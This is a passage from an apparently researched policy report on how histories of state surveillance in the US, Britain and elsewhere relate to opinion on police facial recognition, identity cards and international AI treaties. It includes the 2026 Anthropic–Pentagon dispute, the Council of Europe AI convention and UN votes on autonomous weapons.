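It is less clear that COINTELPRO caused the gap. Black Americans also have current reasons to distrust the technology. Government tests in 2019 found that many facial recognition programs wrongly matched Black and Asian faces more often than white ones. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for theft after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. American police have wrongly arrested at least 12 people because of such errors, according to the ACLU and CDT. Older Americans in the 2019 survey were also more trusting than younger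 ones, which counts against the idea that memories of the 1970s explain the distrust.

There is less evidence on Muslims, because most American surveys include too few to report their views separately. In 2011, 52% of Muslim Americans told Pew that the government's anti-terrorism policies singled out Muslims for extra surveillance. This shows that many felt watched, but not what rules they would want for police AI.

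Past abuse has influenced some local laws. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. One reason given in the ordinance is that governments have historically used surveillance to intimidate and oppress some groups more than others, including racial and religious minorities. In 2024, however, the city's voters loosened its rules on police surveillance technology after a campaign mostly about crime.

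### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the gaps in American surveillance law became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A letter from Senator Warren's office describes a Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026 that required AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

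On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. According to an appeals court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the company's refusal prompted the decision.

A Pentagon spokesman says in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the department has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he calls illegal. The government objected to a company setting limits on the military. O’Neill (2026), writing for a think tank close to President Trump in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, likewise argues that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the government.

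If mass surveillance is already illegal, a contract that forbids it should barely restrict the Pentagon. The ACLU and CDT reply that "lawful" is a weak limit, because agencies can lawfully buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, and the government often decides in secret what the law allows. They also note reports that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA. Anthropic's limits may therefore have allowed some of the surveillance that these groups oppose.

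The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so two courts heard the dispute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic and had no real basis to expect sabotage. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

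On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

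Some of Anthropic's supporters did invoke the 1970s. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), from a coalition that includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, has a footnote citing the Church Committee and Hersh's article on the CIA, but its main argument is about free speech. The ACLU and CDT rely mostly on events since 2013 and don't list the committee's report among their authorities. The judges had to decide whether the government had punished a company for its opinions and whether it had stretched a procurement law, so they had little need to discuss COINTELPRO.

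Politicians spoke mainly about current technology. In Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon’s Fight With Anthropic*, Democratic senator Ron Wyden warns about AI profiles built from data that anyone can buy. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* describes a bill by another Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, that would ban AI-aided mass surveillance of Americans. Most of the senators who objected to the Pentagon's ultimatum were Democrats. But Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) quotes a Republican, Thom Tillis, who also wanted Congress to have a say over a tool that could lead to mass surveillance.

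### British identity cards

Britain issued identity cards to the whole population in September 1939 to help with conscription and rationing, and kept them after the war. In December 1950 a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock, the manager of a dry-cleaning firm, for speeding in London and asked for his card. Willcock refused because he was a Liberal and opposed "this sort of thing". He lost in court, but the country's most senior criminal judge criticised the police for using a wartime power in peacetime. Winston Churchill's government abolished the cards in February 1952.

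Tony Blair's Labour government brought the idea back with the Identity Cards Act of 2006, which created a national register that would include fingerprints. About 80% of people had supported identity cards in a 2004 poll, but by 2006 the public was roughly evenly split. In 2007 the tax authority lost discs with the details of 25 million people, which gave opponents a new argument. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had both opposed the cards, and their coalition government repealed the act in December 2010. The few cards that people had bought became invalid a month later.

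In September 2025 another Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital ID that everyone would need to take a job, hoping to reduce illegal migration. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, and in January 2026 the government dropped the requirement. Andy Burnham, also of Labour, abandoned the whole scheme when he replaced Starmer in July. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) puts the scheme's projected cost at £1.8 billion over three years.

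Many opponents of the digital ID scheme had warned about surveillance, but Burnham's spokesperson said it was being scrapped so that the time and money could go to helping people with the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). Employers must still check that new staff are allowed to work in Britain. Burt (2026), in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*, reports that certified identity checks by private companies were close to becoming mandatory in September, while the debate over a government digital wallet continued.

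### Police facial recognition in Britain

British governments have had much less trouble with facial recognition than with identity cards. London's police first tried live facial recognition in 2016, and parliament has never passed a law specifically about it. The police rely on their general common-law powers, limited by human rights, equality and data protection law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police in South Wales had used facial recognition unlawfully, because their rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force wrote stricter rules and resumed using it.

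The government calls the current rules a patchwork. It consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026, and in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) the Home Office promises a law with specific powers and duties for the police. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says officers could use live facial recognition only where they believe wanted people may be present. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop forces that break the rules. None of this was law when the government announced it on 4 November, but the government was already paying £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

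The government bases its case on arrests. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the police reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year before. Crime may have fallen for other reasons, so crediting the cameras would require a comparison with similar areas.

Germany's 2026 law is stricter than British practice because German federal police normally need a judge's approval to use live facial recognition. This difference isn't clear support for the wariness hypothesis, since the EU AI Act obliges Germany to require independent approval, whatever its past. The Act doesn't bind British police because Britain left the EU in 2020.

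### Recent scandal and party loyalty

Polls show that opinion in both countries can change too quickly for national history to be the cause. In July 2013, a month after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's programmes, 47% of Americans told Pew that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, while 35% said they did not go far enough to protect the country. Two years later Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records. But by December 2015, after attacks in Paris and California, 56% said the policies did not go far enough and 28% said they had gone too far.

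Americans also judge surveillance by who is president. In January 2006, under the Republican George W. Bush, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats found the NSA's surveillance acceptable. In June 2013, under the Democrat Barack Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats did. The 2006 question was about listening to calls without a court order, and the 2013 question was about tracking phone records with one. That difference may explain some of the rise among Democrats, but it can't explain the fall among Republicans, because the second practice sounds milder.

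In Britain the polling company More in Common found that 53% of people supported digital identity cards in June 2025 and 19% opposed them. Just after Starmer announced his plan for the cards that September, 31% were in favour and 45% against. Starmer was already very unpopular, which may have turned people against the cards. Some may also have disliked the details, since it is easier to support an identity card in principle than one that everybody must have to be allowed to work. Either way, most people with an opinion supported identity cards in June 2025 and in 2004, which a lasting British aversion to them can't explain.

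Recent scandals and party loyalty therefore explain changes in opinion better than national history does. They explain some politicians' positions less well. Wyden, for instance, challenged the Obama administration over phone records in 2013, although both men were Democrats. Scandals and party loyalty also leave much of the gap in opinion between Black and white Americans unexplained. Most Black voters support the Democrats, but police have treated Black people worse than white people under governments of both parties.

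National history has had its clearest influence on American judges. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, dates from 1791 and was partly a reaction to British officials who searched colonists' homes and shops under general warrants. In 2018, the Supreme Court referred to those searches when it required a warrant for phone location records.

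## What these histories mean for international agreements on AI

Governments with different pasts may fear different abusers of AI. A former dictatorship may worry most about its own police and a former colony about foreign powers, and both may worry about companies. One argument is that these differences block international agreement, because each government wants rules against a different danger. Another is that governments can still agree where their fears overlap. Few people in any country want a machine to decide whom to kill, for instance. Social scoring could also serve a secret police force, an occupying power or a company, so governments that fear any of these may have reason to restrict it.

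The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, is the best test of both arguments. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its members range from Switzerland to Albania, which had one of Europe's harshest communist dictatorships. Eleven non-members, including the United States and Japan, also took part in the negotiations.

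### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It obliges governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, protect people's privacy and set up independent oversight. People whose rights an AI system has affected must be able to complain and get enough information to contest its decisions.

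The treaty creates no new human rights, as the Council of Europe (2024) explains in its commentary. It also doesn't set up a court. Governments report on what they have done and settle disputes mainly by negotiation.

Governments don't have to apply the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI to AI used to protect their national security, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. They must still obey other international law, including human rights treaties. Ordinary police work is covered unless national security is at stake. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security provision as a blanket exemption.

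For companies that aren't working for the state, each government also chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists three declarations on this choice. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

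### What negotiators dropped

The first draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), was much stricter.

| Subject | First draft, June 2022 | Final treaty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities using biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions | Banned | Each government decides whether to ban it |
| Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment | Banned | Each government decides whether to ban it |
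| Companies | Covered in the same way as public bodies, with a few extra duties for the latter | Each government chooses how to deal with them |
| Exemptions | National defence | National defence and national security |
| Decisions that affect a person's rights | Right to review by a human | Right to contest the decision and complain |

The bans had come from an earlier stage of the work. In 2021 a preparatory committee singled out biometric systems and social scoring in its proposal for possible bans, according to *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI*.

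Few governments commented on the draft in writing. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan called the bans too ambitious and doubted that they were feasible. Malta agreed that governments should regulate social scoring, but not in a law about technology. Sweden asked why the draft singled out these uses. Türkiye, which has had several military coups, wanted the treaty to cover bans in more detail. Its comment fits the wariness hypothesis, but Japan has a history of wartime repression and wanted less ambitious bans.

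A bigger dispute concerned whether the treaty should cover private companies. The law firm Akin Gump reports in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if it did. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, also wanted companies included.

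*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) draws on interviews to explain why American negotiators could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them. Congress was still debating its own approach to AI, and the president had little legal power over private companies' use of it. This explanation does not depend on whether Americans have suffered more from the state or from companies.

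The two sides swapped roles on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, so that a government like China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The EU refused, having just kept national security out of its own AI Act. The legal reason, according to EU Monitor, is that EU treaties leave the matter to each member state. The wariness hypothesis predicts the opposite, since about half of the EU's members are post-authoritarian democracies and the United States is a long-standing democracy.

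Negotiators also softened a passage about repression. A December 2023 draft, which appears in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, includes an option to condemn repressive uses of AI by "some States". In the final preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for repression, including through unlawful surveillance and censorship, without attributing it to any state.

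### Who has signed

By 23 October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the treaty, but only the EU had ratified it. It did so on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify it under President Trump.

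Before the treaty takes effect, only members of the Council of Europe and states that took part in the negotiations can sign. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, which leaves 30 other states that could have signed. The table groups them informally by their past.

| Group | Signed | Had not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Long democracies | Andorra, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, United States | Australia, Costa Rica, Monaco |
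| Post-authoritarian democracies | Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Ukraine, Uruguay | Argentina, Peru, Serbia |
| Hard to place | Israel, Japan | Azerbaijan, Holy See, Mexico, Türkiye |

Nine of the twelve long democracies signed, and so did nine of the twelve post-authoritarian ones. Council of Europe membership predicts signing better. Fifteen of its 19 members outside the EU signed, compared with five of the 11 non-members that took part in the negotiations. Alliances may matter too, since eight of the nine NATO members outside the EU signed, compared with 12 of the other 21 states. With only 30 states, chance could explain part of these differences. Many of the signatories in eastern Europe also want to join the EU, and would then have to apply its stricter AI Act anyway.

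The size of a country's AI industry is a better guide to what its government demanded than to whether it signed the treaty. The five governments that fought to exclude companies from the treaty all have substantial technology industries, but both the United States and San Marino signed it.

India, Kenya and South Africa are missing from the table because they didn't take part in the negotiations and so couldn't sign. The Council of Europe had opened the talks to interested states that shared its values. Hoxtell reports that Ghana, Cameroon, Brazil and South Korea have since shown interest in becoming observers. Once the treaty is in force, such countries can be invited to join if every existing party agrees. The absence of most former colonies is therefore better evidence of who took part in the talks than of how colonial rule shaped their views.

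Signing is also weak evidence that a government will restrain itself. Georgia signed on the first day, and its police have since used facial recognition to identify and fine people at anti-government protests.

### Sovereignty at the United Nations

Former colonies have more influence at the United Nations (UN), where every country has a vote. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who write an annual summary of research on AI's benefits and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules or deal with military AI.

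The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American officials argued that the UN was exceeding its powers and should not dictate how countries govern AI. This objection to outside control came from the leading AI power, while many former colonies voted for the panel.

Former colonies do invoke sovereignty and unequal power in other texts. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. The group called for a central role for the UN, respect for national sovereignty and more attention to the needs of developing countries. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN members also called for developing countries to have a fuller part in governing AI. These demands overlap with the criticism of data colonialism,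 but governments make them mainly to gain access to technology and a say in its rules.

An Indian minister may invoke sovereignty to keep control of Indians' data. Russia and China, which also belong to BRICS, can invoke it to reject criticism of repression at home. A shared demand for sovereignty therefore doesn't show that governments want the same limits on AI.

African governments rejected an appeal to sovereignty in 2024, when Russia tried to add a clause against UN intervention in domestic affairs to the Pact for the Future, the agreement that contains the Global Digital Compact. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African group, proposed that the General Assembly not consider the change, and the proposal passed by 143 votes to 7. The African group may have acted mainly to save a deal that had taken months to negotiate, but fear of foreign interference did not stop it from supporting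 a global agreement.

### Votes on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them at the UN for more than a decade, and the General Assembly has voted on them several times since 2023.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

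These resolutions support further talks and don't ban any weapon, but the majorities behind them include former colonies, former dictatorships and long-established democracies. Latin American and Caribbean governments had gone further in February 2023 by calling for a treaty to keep weapons under meaningful human control (the Belén Communiqué). Many of these countries have experienced both colonial rule and military dictatorship. West African governments made a similar call in Freetown in 2024.

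India and Pakistan show that a shared colonial past can explain little about countries' positions on autonomous weapons. Britain ruled both until 1947, but Pakistan has called for a ban on these weapons since 2013, while India voted against the 2023 resolution and considers a treaty premature. India has larger armed forces and a stronger technology industry, so it may expect to gain more from such weapons.

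The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025, after Trump returned to office. Russia voted against all three, and Israel joined the opponents in 2025. These countries have little in common historically, but all have advanced weapons programmes.

### The Paris and Delhi declarations

Governments have also made voluntary declarations at AI summits. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India, France and Germany, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined. The British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation and against working with authoritarian governments on AI.

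Vance's warning shows that fear of a foreign abuser can obstruct agreement. But France and Germany also worry about China, and they still signed a voluntary text alongside China, which suggests that the fear itself was not the main obstacle.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China were among 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed a declaration. It is voluntary and concentrates on spreading AI's benefits, including better access for poorer countries. At the same summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could support the declaration because it didn't impose any.

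### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that they would start a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for AI to remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

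The history of state abuse plays little visible part in these talks. Both governments have strong reasons to avoid an accidental war, whatever they have done to their own citizens.

### Do different fears block agreement?

The argument that different fears block agreement is partly right, because the main disputes over the Council of Europe's treaty concerned governments' own security services, repressive foreign states and companies. But governments' positions rarely matched their countries' histories. The EU's members took a common position despite their different histories, and the United States changed its vote on weapons after a change of president. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also links the treaty's scope to the setting in which states negotiated it.

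A defender of the argument could reply that the governments most likely to disagree, those of China, India and Russia, took no part in the treaty talks. Their absence seriously limits this evidence, because we can't tell whether they would have blocked a deal. The UN texts are more informative because they include these countries, but governments also find it easier to agree to texts that don't bind them.

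More evidence supports the argument that countries can agree on rules where their fears overlap. The table lists clauses that countries with very different pasts have accepted.

| Clause | Text | Who accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can contest AI decisions that seriously affect their rights | Council of Europe treaty | 20 countries and the EU | Binding on those that ratify, once in force |
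| No social scoring or mass surveillance with AI | UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 countries, including China and Russia | None |
| AI should not make life-and-death decisions | UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 countries, including China and Russia | None |
| No use of AI that cannot comply with human rights law | General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All UN members, by consensus | None |

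The United States was not a member of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, in 2021, so it did not take part in adopting the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. China accepted the recommendation, but that did not commit the country to dismantling its surveillance systems. A government can support a ban on "mass surveillance" while insisting that its own cameras are ordinary policing.

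Agreement is much harder when a clause would bind governments and restrict something they already do. Police in many democracies use facial recognition, and the ban on biometric identification was dropped from the Council of Europe's treaty. EU governments also asked for exceptions to the AI Act's limits on biometric identification. But none of the requests that Maggiore and colleagues found in the EU documents concerned social scoring, which democratic governments hardly use. The EU's ban on social scoring binds member states whatever their history.

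The ban on social scoring nevertheless disappeared from the Council of Europe's treaty too. The written objections were about whether such bans were feasible and belonged in a treaty on AI, and none defended social scoring. Hoxtell also finds that negotiators preferred a flexible treaty with many signatories to a stricter one with few. Governments therefore need to agree on the form of a rule as well as on the danger it addresses. The treaty lets its parties add agreements on specific subjects, so those that want a binding ban on social scoring could still adopt one without reopening the disputes over companies and national security.
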